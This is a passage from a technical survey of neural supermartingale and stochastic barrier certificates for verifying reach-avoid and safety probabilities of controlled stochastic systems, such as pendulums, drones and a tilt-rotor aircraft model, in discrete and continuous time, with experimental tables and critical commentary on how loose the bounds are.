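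Badings and colleagues ran each combination of task, threshold and method with ten random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes per run. They counted a combination as a failure if three or more seeds ran out of time. They also tested each of the two changes alone, and a baseline with neither, to separate their effects. The table gives the highest threshold that passed.

| Task | State dimension | Both changes | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Baseline |
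|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Linear system, hard layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 99% | None | None |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 90% | 80% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99% | 80% |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 90% | Failed at 90% |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | None | None | None |

Most of the improvement on the easier tasks comes from the logarithm. Better Lipschitz bounds alone raise the pendulum's certified probability only from 80% to 90%, because they can't remove the exponential growth in steepness. The hard layout and the planar robot need both the logarithm and the better bounds. The certificates for the hard layout were also much steeper, with an average Lipschitz bound of 545 at the top threshold, compared with 120 for the pendulum.

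With both changes, certifying a higher probability takes little extra time. The pendulum search took 77 seconds on average for 80% and 137 seconds for 99.9999%, which permits a failure rate 200,000 times lower.

The baseline reached 80% on the pendulum, below the 92.1% that Žikelić and colleagues reported under different rules. They allowed three hours and reported the best value found. The baseline is a new implementation with a limit of 30 minutes, and at least eight of ten seeds had to succeed. The next threshold above 80% was 90%, so the highest probability this implementation can certify may be anywhere between the two.

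The drone result is weaker than the others. The method certified probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds. Under the rule for the other tasks, this would count as a failure, even at three times their time limit. Badings and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

The method's main stated limitation is the dimension of the state space. The verifier's starting grid has about 20,000 points for the pendulum and more than a million for the drone, even though the drone's grid is coarser. Halving the spacing everywhere multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. Refining only where necessary slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

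Some of these certificates may prove a higher probability than the stated threshold. Condition 3 makes the underlying RASM shrink by a factor of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ per step on average, and Žikelić and colleagues used this property to derive a tighter bound for chained controllers. As an illustration, suppose a logRASM for 99.9999% has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and can't rise by more than 2 in one step. It then takes at least seven steps to climb to 13.8, and the failure bound improves by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, from 1 in a million to about 3 in 100 million. Badings and colleagues note that their results would carry over to such certificates, but they didn't test them.

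### How much room the tasks leave

The layouts are easy, so a figure like 99.9999% reflects a less demanding test than it suggests. In one step, the pendulum's motor can change the velocity by 400 times as much as the largest disturbance can, and a single action is enough to solve the linear system.

A single action is also enough for the triple integrator, even though it has three dimensions. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for its state variables, the equations are

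$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.045\,b_t + 0.35\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.045\,c_t + 0.45\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

$$c_{t+1} = 0.9\,c_t + 0.5\,u_t + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is at most 0.01 in the first two variables and 0.005 in the third. The initial states have their first two variables both between 0.2 and 0.25, or both between −0.25 and −0.2, and the third between −0.1 and 0.1. The target is the cube where all three are between −0.2 and 0.2. An action of 0.205 towards the centre brings every initial state into the cube in a single step, whatever the disturbance. The nearest unsafe state has its first two variables at 0.9.

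The triple integrator result shows that the verifier can handle a three-dimensional grid at 99.9999%, but it is poor evidence that the method can certify difficult three-dimensional control.

The hard layout is a better test. The first variable starts between 1.3 and 1.4, or in the mirror image of that range, and has to come down to 0.2. The unsafe patch lies in the way, where the first variable is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second is between −0.2 and 0.2. A controller can push the second variable down to about −1, hold it there while the first passes the patch, and then bring it back. This takes about a dozen steps and works under any disturbances when the noise is at most 0.01 per step, so the task requires planning but involves little risk.

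The planar robot has to go from a region at the lower right of a square to one at the upper left, and an obstacle lies on the straight line between their centres. The gap to the right of that obstacle is 0.8 wide, and noise moves the robot by at most 0.01 per coordinate in one step.

The drone model is a point moving in a plane, with a position and a velocity in each of two directions. It leaves out the tilt and rotation that a full quadrotor model includes. Noise affects only the velocities, by at most 0.01 per step, whereas the controller can change each by up to 0.25. Obstacle avoidance has by far the strongest noise relative to control, with disturbances of up to 0.05 compared with movements of 0.2.

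### Whether these systems can fail at all

The true failure probability may be exactly zero for some of the certified controllers. The disturbance is at most 0.01 per step, so a controller that corrects every drift in time never fails. Under Gaussian noise, the failure probability would be positive on tasks like the linear system, because any state could jump into the unsafe set.

Neither a RASM nor a logRASM can certify a probability of exactly 1 on these tasks, so the highest threshold tried reflects the experimenters' choice more than any property of the system, and the looseness ratio would be infinite.

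A worst-case analysis could determine whether a given controller can fail. It starts with the set of initial states, computes a region that contains every possible next state under all permitted disturbances, and repeats this from each new region. If all of these states enter the target without touching the unsafe set, failure is impossible. If a region overlaps the unsafe set, the approximation alone may have caused the overlap, and an optimiser can search for a sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

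Finding such a sequence would usually prove that the failure probability is positive, because slightly different disturbances would also cause a failure, but the probability could still be tiny. Under the triangular distribution, a disturbance exceeds 90% of its maximum in a given direction with probability 0.005. If failure requires ten such disturbances in a row, the probability that it occurs in a given run of ten steps is about $10^{-23}$. Badings and colleagues report neither a worst-case analysis nor simulated failure rates, so their results can't distinguish a true failure rate of 1 in 10 million from zero.

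In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (November 2026) study systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that can take any value within fixed limits. They prove that if at least one state has a positive probability of remaining safe forever, the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no permitted sequence of noise values can make the system leave.

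The simple rule that always succeeds on the pendulum creates such a set if it swings the rod back whenever the angle exceeds 0.15. Once the angle is below 0.15 in either direction, it never again exceeds about 0.17 for any disturbances within the limits.

To find robust invariant sets, Wu and colleagues look for a function that is negative outside the safe set and whose value no permitted disturbance can take from nonnegative to negative in one step. This condition depends on the bounds of the noise but not on its distribution. A reach-avoid guarantee with such a set as its target would extend to all later time, whereas the certificates of Badings and colleagues cover only the time up to the first visit to the target.

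### Training changes the controller

In Badings and colleagues' method, as in the original, the learner also adjusts the controller, so a fixed controller might not pass. They point out that this is effectively a different problem from the policy verification in their paper's title.

The certified pendulum controllers respond only slightly to changes in state. Their average Lipschitz bound was 0.70 at the 80% threshold and 0.47 at 99.9999%, so at the higher threshold a change of 0.1 in the angle alters the motor command by less than 0.05. This small response is enough because the motor is strong. A smaller $L_\pi$ also makes the check easier by reducing the margin between grid points, but favoring such controllers could be a handicap on tasks that need abrupt reactions.

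Badings and colleagues tested how much the starting controller matters by repeating the 2D tasks at 99.9999% with controllers from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, trained for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps. They used standard implementations with no penalty for steepness. With one set of training settings, 5 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and training length failed on the pendulum. With another set, all 12 passed on the pendulum, but some controllers trained for a million steps failed on the hard layout. Longer training tended to make certification slightly slower.

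The method can start from many different controllers, though it may need tuning for each task. Trying several settings does not weaken the guarantee, because a certificate that passes the check is valid no matter how many attempts came before it.

### Discrete-time work since then

Later discrete-time research has mostly extended certificates in other ways rather than raising the certified probabilities for neural controllers. Abate and colleagues connect certificates with value functions, the estimates of future reward from each state that reinforcement learning computes. Their theory covers continuous systems, but they tested it on a finite grid world and for properties that hold with probability 1.

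*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolbox for systems with Gaussian noise. Across more than 30 case studies, the toolbox gave better safety bounds than existing tools and supported higher dimensions than its closest competitor. It certifies safety alone, for linear, polynomial and piecewise affine systems, so its values can't be compared directly with reach-avoid probabilities for neural controllers. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, still describes scalability as an acute need.

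*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does not require an exact plant model. It treats unknown constants as extra state variables that never change, so one certificate can cover a range of constants. The search for a certificate uses polynomials, and the test systems are random walks. In the main example, the state is a single number that has to rise from about 2 to at least 90 with 90% probability, while the drift and the scale of the noise are uncertain.

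*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the assumption after deployment. This matters most for very high certified probabilities. When failures are expected only once in a million runs, counting them would reveal a wrong model far too late. But the certificate's value should fall on average at every step, and a monitor can test that continuously.

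The monitor tracks the wealth from a series of bets that the certificate will fall by less than required. The wealth starts at one unit and rises or falls with each observed change. While the condition holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. The inequality that underlies RASMs then implies that the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so an alarm set at 100 has the same bound on false alarms, however long the monitor runs.

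In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot moves towards its target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. The certificate is the remaining distance. If the robot instead slips half the time on a steep slope, a monitor that bets its whole stake at each step increases that stake by about 15% per step in a typical run and raises an alarm after about 34 steps. The monitor can only detect violations in states that the robot visits, so the absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the certificate elsewhere.

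## Pendulums and larger systems in continuous time

The certificates described so far treat time as a sequence of steps and ignore what happens between them. A real pendulum moves continuously. To cover that motion, a certificate needs a plant model in continuous time, usually a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

$$dX_t = f(X_t, \pi(X_t))\,dt + g(X_t)\,dW_t.$$

The drift $f$ is the rate at which the state would change without noise, and the diffusion $g$ sets how strongly the noise acts. $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a period of length $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $h$.

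### What changes without time steps

In the discrete-time pendulum task, a good controller can rule out failure altogether because the disturbances have a fixed limit. If Brownian noise acts on the velocity, every controller has some chance of failing, however small, because the noise has no maximum size.

In continuous time, failures between time steps also count. A Brownian path that starts below a given level is exactly twice as likely to cross it during a second as to be above it when the second ends. A model that checks the state only at the end of that second would therefore miss half of the paths that cross.

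Replacing an SDE with a discrete model also changes the dynamics. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example $dX = -\tfrac12 X\,dt + dW$. The average of $X$ shrinks to 61% of its value in one unit of time, but to 50% in the discrete model with the same coefficients.

A verifier can only check a bounded region, and unbounded noise may push the state out of it. This is easier to handle in continuous time, where a path must cross the region's edge to leave, so it is enough to count the edge as unsafe. In discrete time, Gaussian noise could carry the state past the edge in a single jump.

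### The generator condition

A discrete-time certificate $V$ has to fall on average from one step to the next. In continuous time, the condition concerns its average rate of change instead. The infinitesimal generator $\mathcal{G}$ gives this rate for each state $x$:

$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(X_h) \mid X_0 = x] - V(x)}{h}.$$

With one state variable, it equals

$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)^2\,V''(x).$$

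The first term is the effect of the drift. The second is the effect of the noise, which can raise the average of $V$ even when it pushes equally in both directions. If $V$ curves upwards, a push towards higher values adds more than an equal push the other way subtracts.

The other conditions are those of a RASM, with $\beta$ as the level that $V$ must reach in the unsafe set. If $\mathcal{G}V$ is also negative everywhere outside the target and unsafe sets, the reach-avoid probability is at least $1 - 1/\beta$.

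The proof rests on Dynkin's formula, which says that the expected value of $V$ at a random stopping time $\tau$ is its starting value plus the accumulated effect of the generator:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(X_\tau)] = V(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^\tau \mathcal{G}V(X_s)\,ds\right].$$

Let $\tau$ be the first time the state enters the target or the unsafe set. The integral is then at most zero, so the expected final value is at most 1. As in the discrete-time proof, the probability of ending in the unsafe set is therefore at most $1/\beta$. The runtime monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues also works in continuous time, although it samples the system only at discrete times, because a generator condition that holds at every instant also bounds the expected change between two observations.

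A population model shows how the noise term limits the bound. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, uses the equation

$$dX = -X\,dt + \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\,X\,dW.$$

The state starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and has to fall to 0.1 before it reaches 1. A natural candidate is $V(x) = (x/0.9)^k$, which is at most 1 in the initial set. Its generator is

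$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = k\left(-1 + \frac{k-1}{4}\right)V(x) = \frac{k(k-5)}{4}\,V(x),$$

which is negative for any positive $k$ below 5. At the unsafe level $x = 1$, $V$ equals $0.9^{-k}$, so the certified probability is $1 - 0.9^k$. This gives 19% for $k = 2$, 34% for $k = 4$, and almost 41% as $k$ approaches 5. Without noise, any $k$ would work and the bound could come as close to 100% as desired.

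The true worst-case probability is 0.4095, and the best of these certificates come very close to it. Xue proves that polynomial certificates can come arbitrarily close to the true value if the noise acts in every direction and some smoothness conditions hold. An automated search certified 0.408 for the population model. In a two-dimensional example with a true probability of 0.9846, it certified 0.98, a looseness ratio of 1.3. Neither example has a neural controller, and the theorem doesn't cover the pendulums below, where noise acts only on the velocity.

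The generator contains second derivatives, so the certificate network has to be smooth. ReLU networks have kinks, so the methods below use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the generator to certificates with kinks, but the property it certifies is reaching a target with probability 1.

### Reaching a target and staying there

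Neustroev and colleagues built the first neural supermartingale certificates with proofs for continuous-time systems. For a fixed controller, they certify that the system reaches the target safely and then stays there. They use four levels of $V$, with $\alpha_S < \beta_S < \alpha_{RA} < \beta_{RA}$.

$V$ must be at most $\alpha_{RA}$ in the initial set and at least $\beta_{RA}$ in the unsafe set. Inside the target there must be a smaller region where $V$ is at most $\beta_S$. The generator must be negative wherever $V$ lies between $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_{RA}$. The two resulting bounds are

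$$\Pr[\text{reach-avoid}] \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha_{RA}}{\beta_{RA}}, \qquad \Pr[\text{stay}] \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha_S}{\beta_S}.$$

The stay bound applies only from the time $V$ falls to $\alpha_S$. Before then, the system may enter the target, leave it and return.

The stay bound can't hold as stated for the pendulum. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but the pendulum's noise is equally strong in every state. In each second, the noise has at least some fixed positive chance of pushing the velocity out of the target range, so the pendulum eventually leaves the target with probability 1 under any controller. The ratio $\alpha_S/\beta_S$ limits the chance that $V$ rises from $\alpha_S$ to $\beta_S$ before falling back, but $V$ can fall back and rise again any number of times.

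The reach-avoid bound doesn't have this problem, because its proof stops the process at the first arrival. In the talk *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) warns against confusing a certificate, which is a fixed function, with the random process used in the proof. One function can produce many supermartingales, depending on where the proof stops the process.

Neustroev and colleagues find a certificate with a learner-verifier loop like the discrete-time one, using interval bounds on both $V$ and its generator in each cell. The generator bounds are often too loose, so the verifier splits the cells where the check fails and rechecks them.

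The experiments cover two systems, each with two state variables. One is a pendulum with a neural controller. The other is geometric Brownian motion (GBM), in which the noise is proportional to the state, with the linear controller $\pi(x) = -x$. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| System | Time per verification | Verifications per run |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 14.9 s | 3.2 |
| 2D GBM | 21.1 s | 11.2 |

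The main text gives no certified probabilities. *Training with Hard Constraints*, which reuses both tasks, cites a required probability of 95% for them. A successful run with that threshold proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 95%. The saved results don't show whether any run proved more. They record only the seed, run time, verification result and final training epoch, according to Ecosyste.ms' *neural-continuous-time-supermartingale-certificates*, a catalogue entry for the code.

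### Training on the bounds themselves

The usual loop trains on sampled points and uses a separate verifier for the proof. *Training with Hard Constraints*, by Kong, Escobar and colleagues, combines the two steps. Its method, Hard-SAT, also divides the state space into cells, but it uses the interval bounds as the training loss.

Suppose the threshold is 95%, which requires $\beta = 20$. If the interval bounds show only that $V$ is at least 18.5 on a cell in the unsafe set, that cell adds 1.5 to the loss. A cell in the initial set where $V$ might be as high as 1.2 adds 0.2, and a cell where the generator might be as high as 0.3 adds 0.3 plus a small margin. When the total reaches zero, every condition holds on every cell, and the certificate is valid without further checks.

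The bounds are differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce them directly. Training thus favours certificates that are easy to verify as well as correct. Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cells. Hard-SAT therefore splits only the cells with the worst violations, and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. If it runs out of time, it returns "UNSAT", which means only that this search found no certificate.

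### Verified systems with up to five dimensions

Kong and colleagues first applied Hard-SAT to given controllers. For comparison, they reran the earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues without the stay conditions. They set the probability threshold at 95% in advance, so every completed case has a certified probability of 95%. Times and cell counts are averages over five runs.

| System | State dimension | Controller | Earlier method: time | Earlier method: cells | Hard-SAT: time | Hard-SAT: cells |
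|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Neural | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| GBM | 2 | Linear | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| GBM | 3 | Linear | Out of memory | 434,186 | 640 s | 7,319 |
| GBM | 4 | Linear | Not run | – | 1.2 h | 61,228 |
| GBM | 5 | Linear | Not run | – | 31.7 h | 342,208 |

Hard-SAT needed far fewer cells but took three times as long on the pendulum. Its run time grew 27-fold from four dimensions to five. If it grew by the same factor again, a six-dimensional system would take about five weeks.

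The pendulum starts within 45 degrees of hanging straight down and has to swing up to within 90 degrees of upright, at no more than 4 radians per second. The motor can accelerate the rod eight times as strongly as gravity. Over a hundredth of a second, the motor can change the velocity by 1.6 radians per second, while noise typically changes it by about 0.2. The 95% certified in continuous time isn't comparable with the 99.9999% certified in discrete time, because the discrete-time pendulum starts near upright and its noise is bounded.

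The GBM tasks test the verifier more than the controller. The linear controller pulls the state towards the origin, where the target lies, and the unsafe block is on the far side. That block shrinks from 10% of the state space in two dimensions to 1% in three and 0.01% in five, though the edge of the region also counts as unsafe. The five-dimensional result shows that Hard-SAT can handle a certificate of that size, but it involves no neural controller.

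### Training the controller and certificate together

The controller affects only the generator condition, so the same loss can also train the controller. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems. Hard-SAT certified a reach-avoid probability of 95% for each, and all simulated runs succeeded.

| System | State dimension | Controller | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Neural, 8 hidden neurons | 291 s | 3,944 |
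| GBM with an off-centre target | 2 | Neural, 16 hidden neurons | 342 s | 1,681 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | Single linear layer | 3.9 h | 68,502 |
| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | Neural, 64 hidden neurons | 22.8 h | 167,411 |

The GBM task is harder than the verified one because its target is off-centre. The system's own dynamics spiral towards the origin, which now lies outside the target, so the controller has to steer against them.

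The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow quickly. The controller must steer the state into a small cube around the origin without letting it leave a larger one. The paper lists the controller as neural, but it has a single layer and no activation function, which makes it ordinary linear feedback.

The XV-15 is a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft that moves from hovering to forward flight by tilting its rotors. The model's three state variables are airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. The controller sets the thrust, angle of attack and tilting rate. It has to more than double the airspeed and reduce the tilt from about 60 to about 30 degrees. Kong and colleagues also simulated the controller they had trained on samples before Hard-SAT improved it. Both controllers reached the target, but the final one used smoother inputs.

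This is the most realistic plant model in either table and the largest system with a truly neural controller. But its three state variables leave out most of an aircraft's motion, including turns and rolls.

The paper doesn't give the number of simulation runs, so the simulated rate of 100% doesn't show how loose the 95% bound is. Fifty-nine runs without a failure would be enough to support a success rate of 95%, while 1,000 such runs would imply a looseness ratio of at least about 17.

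### Sampled states instead of cells

To go beyond five dimensions, Kong and colleagues give up the cells and check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They first train a certificate network in the ordinary way. Then they freeze all of it except the last layer, whose output is a weighted sum of features $\phi_j$:

$$V(x) = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(x), \qquad \mathcal{G}V(x) = \sum_j \theta_j\,\mathcal{G}\phi_j(x).$$

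At any state, both expressions are linear in the weights $\theta_j$. Each sampled state therefore contributes a few linear inequalities, and finding the weights that allow the largest $\beta$ is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even with a million samples. This step was essential because the pre-trained weights violated at least one condition in every case.

The guarantee comes from a theorem about such programs. Suppose the last layer has $d$ parameters and the number of samples $N$ is at least

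$$N \ge \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\delta) + d)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Then, with confidence $1-\delta$, a new random state violates the conditions with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A large violating region would almost certainly have contained some of the samples, and the linear program would have corrected it. The state dimension doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the method scales well.

The table gives the results for $\delta = 10^{-9}$. The probability columns contain $1 - 1/\beta$, which is a valid bound only if the conditions also hold at the unsampled states. The controllers are the same as in the verification tests, and the ten-dimensional GBM also has the linear controller.

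| System | State dimension | Conditional probability, 100,000 samples | Conditional probability, 1 million samples | $\varepsilon$, 1 million samples | Time, 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.000056 | 30 s |
| GBM | 2 | 99.991% | 99.9991% | 0.00013 | 92 s |
| GBM | 3 | 99.991% | 99.991% | 0.00013 | 93 s |
| GBM | 4 | 99.991% | 99.991% | 0.000056 | 31 s |
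| GBM | 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.000056 | 31 s |
| GBM | 10 | 99.994% | 99.9994% | 0.00013 | 94 s |

The value of $\varepsilon$ varies with the size of the last hidden layer, which has 16 neurons in the systems with $\varepsilon = 0.000056$ and 64 in the others. Two of the conditional probabilities rise with the number of samples, which is odd because adding samples to the same program only adds constraints and so can't increase the largest possible $\beta$. The two runs may have used different samples or features, or the table may contain a misprint.

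### Why the sampled guarantee is weaker

The confidence $1-10^{-9}$ in the last row applies to the size of the region where the conditions may fail, so the row does not show that the probability is at least 99.9994% with that confidence. Nobody knows where that region is, and it may not exist. If it does, Dynkin's formula no longer yields the bound, because $V$ may rise on average while the state is inside the region. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the probability doesn't fix this, since $\varepsilon$ measures how often a randomly sampled state violates the conditions. The controlled system doesn't visit states at random, and it may pass through a tiny region on every run.

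In ten dimensions, the violating region may not be narrow. Kong and colleagues drew 70% of their samples from outside the initial, target and unsafe sets, so with a million samples the region could fill up to 0.019% of the space there. A ten-dimensional cube of that volume has sides of 85 units, 42% as long as those of the whole state space, because $0.42^{10}$ is about 0.00017. The target is a cube with sides of 50 units, so the violating region could enclose it, and every successful run would then have to pass through that region.

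A smooth network that meets the conditions at a million points probably doesn't fail on such a scale, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a failure. To rule it out, a verifier would have to bound how much $V$ and its generator can change between samples. It would then again have to cover the state space with small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension.

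## Finite-horizon bounds when the plant model is itself learned

Every certificate so far relies on hand-written equations of the plant. For some machines, such as soft robots, good equations don't exist or are too hard to obtain. Engineers can instead record how the machine moves and train a neural network to predict its next state. If that network serves as the plant model, a certificate applies to the network's predictions, and to the machine only as far as those predictions are accurate.

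The guarantees below cover a fixed number of steps, from one to 50. Many concern only safety and use a certificate that, unlike a RASM, may increase slightly on average.

### A certificate that may rise

A stochastic barrier function $B$ gives every state a nonnegative number and meets three further conditions:

1. $B(x) \le a$ in every initial state.
2. $B(x) \ge 1$ in every unsafe state.
3. In every safe state, the expected value of $B$ after one step is at most $B(x) + b$.

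The probability of entering the unsafe set within $N$ steps is then at most $a + bN$.

The proof works like the one for RASMs, except that the expected value of $B$ can grow by at most $b$ per step. After $N$ steps it is at most $a + bN$. The failure probability can't exceed this expected value, because every failed run contributes at least 1 to the average.

With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.0001$, the guarantee weakens as follows.

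| Steps | Failure bound | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 89.9% |
| 9,990 | 1 | 0% |

At ten steps per second, this guarantee lasts less than 17 minutes. Certifying a 99.9% probability for an hour at that rate would require $b$ to be below about 3 in 100 million, even with $a = 0$.

Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded safe set, so a useful barrier needs some allowance $b > 0$. With $b = 0$, the same bound would hold for every horizon, including an infinite one, so $a$ would have to be at least 1 and the barrier would certify nothing.

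Adding up the allowance at each step loosens the bound only slightly over short horizons. If each step carried an independent failure risk of 0.0001, the true failure probability after 1,000 steps would be 9.5%, close to the 10% that $bN$ allows. After 10,000 steps it would be 63%, but $bN$ would reach 100%, so the barrier would certify nothing. Bounds that decay exponentially avoid this problem.

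### One network for the plant and its controller

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) applies such barriers to learned models of five systems. Three are simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole (cartpole), and a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint (acrobot). An expert controller, either a look-up table or a neural network, produced the training data for these three. The other two are models of the Husky, a wheeled robot that has to stay in a lane. Its controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

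For each system, a single network was trained to predict the next state under the existing controller. The controller is thus part of the learned plant model, and the verifier doesn't treat it separately. For the Husky, a first network learned the robot's dynamics from a physics simulator, and the final network learned to imitate that network combined with the controller.

The barrier is a degree-4 polynomial. To check condition 3, the method splits the safe set into cells and bounds the network's output in each cell between two linear functions. An optimiser then searches for a polynomial that meets the condition for every output between those two functions.

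A variant that needs less computation encloses the output between two constants instead of linear functions. For the pendulum network with one hidden layer and 120 cells, it certified only 46.8%, compared with 99.5% for the linear functions under the same noise, so its certified failure bound is about 100 times higher.

When the certified value is below 95%, the method adds a safety correction to the controller. In each cell where $B$ could rise too much, it chooses a fixed extra input that pushes the next state towards the lowest point of $B$. The correction is not neural, and the method assumes the extra input changes the network's prediction in a known, linear way.

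The table shows the results for the finest division into cells that Mazouz and colleagues tried for each network.

| System | State dimension | Original controller | Hidden layers × neurons | Certified | Certified with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Table or neural | 1 × 64 | 99.5% | Not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | Table or neural | 3 × 64 | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Table or neural | 5 × 64 | 49.2% | 95.1% |
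| Cartpole | 4 | Table or neural | 1 × 128 | 59.9% | 98.5% |
| Cartpole | 4 | Table or neural | 2 × 128 | 33.1% | 99.7% |
| Husky | 4 | Neural | 1 × 256 | 53.9% | 95.3% |
| Husky | 4 | Neural | 2 × 256 | 38.4% | 95.1% |
| Husky | 5 | Neural | 1 × 512 | 0% | 95.1% |
| Acrobot | 6 | Table or neural | 1 × 512 | 8.8% | 95.1% |

So many corrected values are just above 95% because the method stops as soon as it passes that threshold.

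The pendulum rows suggest that deeper networks are harder to certify even when they model the same pendulum. Each extra layer loosens the linear bounds on the network's output. But loose bounds may not explain all the low values. In a 100-step run that Mazouz and colleagues plotted for the three-layer model, the pendulum left the safe set without the correction and stayed inside with it.

### A horizon of one step

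The values of $b$ imply that all these percentages cover a single step. For example, the pendulum's 46.8% comes with $b = 0.531$, so over two steps $bN$ alone would exceed 1 and the certified probability would be zero.

The conditions on $B$ don't depend on $N$, so the same barrier gives a bound for longer horizons. For the one-layer pendulum, where $b$ is 0.005, the 99.5% bound falls to about 95% over 10 steps, 50% over 100 steps, and zero over 200 steps.

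The probability bounds for the corrected systems fall much more slowly as the horizon grows, because their $b$ is $10^{-6}$. If that value is exact, the bound for the two-layer cartpole drops only from 99.7% to 99.6% over 1,000 steps. But every corrected row has the same value, so it may be a limit of the computation rather than a property of each system.

The Husky shows how loose an uncorrected value can be. The robot starts within 0.1 of the lane's centre, and the edges are 1 away. At the highest modelled speed, it moves at most 0.05 in a 0.1-second step. It can't leave the lane in one step unless the noise is very large, yet the certificate for the four-dimensional model allows a failure probability of up to 46%. This is partly because condition 3 applies the same $b$ to every safe state, including those near the edge that the robot can't reach in time.

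The acrobot result has a more basic problem. The model describes each angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. Mazouz and colleagues verify a region where the cosines are between −0.1 and 0.1 and the sines between −0.6 and 0.6, so the squares add up to at most 0.37. Unless they rescaled these variables, the 95.1% applies only to inputs that a real acrobot can't produce.

### Ten steps with simpler barriers

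In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) returned to the learned pendulum with a horizon of 10 steps. Both the plant model and the controller are neural networks. The rod must stay within 12 degrees of upright, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 acts on both state variables. The rod starts within 0.01 radians of upright, compared with 0.087 in the 2022 tests.

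Their barrier assigns one constant to each cell. Condition 3 then needs only the probabilities of moving from each cell to the others, for which the method computes upper and lower limits. Suppose a cell has the value 0.02. In the worst case within those limits, the state moves to a cell with value 0.01 with probability 0.70, to one with value 0.05 with probability 0.29, and out of the safe set with probability 0.01. The expected next value is

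$$0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.29 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0315,$$

so this cell requires $b$ to be at least 0.0115. A linear program can choose the constants for all cells at once and find the best bound for the given division.

For the pendulum, a piecewise constant barrier with 480 cells certified a probability of 1.00 after rounding, and a polynomial barrier and a neural barrier each certified 0.999. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) introduced the method used for the neural barrier, in which the certificate is a network that a verifier has to check. The neural barrier took 78 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the polynomial barrier and about one for the piecewise constant barrier.

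The choice of barrier matters more when the safe set has holes. For a two-dimensional linear system with known equations and two small obstacles, a polynomial barrier of degree 30 certified a safety probability of only 7.5% over 10 steps, while the neural and piecewise constant barriers certified 93%. The polynomial must reach 1 on each obstacle, which is only 0.04 wide, and can't drop steeply enough around it, so it is 1 or above almost everywhere.

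Polynomials also tend to rise far above 1 outside the safe set. Condition 3 averages over these values, so it can weight a small chance of leaving the set several times too heavily. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, trace this to the standard conditions, which they show are stricter than necessary on unsafe states. They derive looser conditions that still give a valid bound for both safety and reach-avoid. A piecewise constant barrier avoids the problem because it equals 1 everywhere outside the safe set.

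### When the weights are uncertain

An ordinary neural network makes confident predictions even where it had little training data. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over weights, given the data, instead of fixed weights. Where data are scarce, networks drawn from this distribution make different predictions, so the overall prediction is more uncertain.

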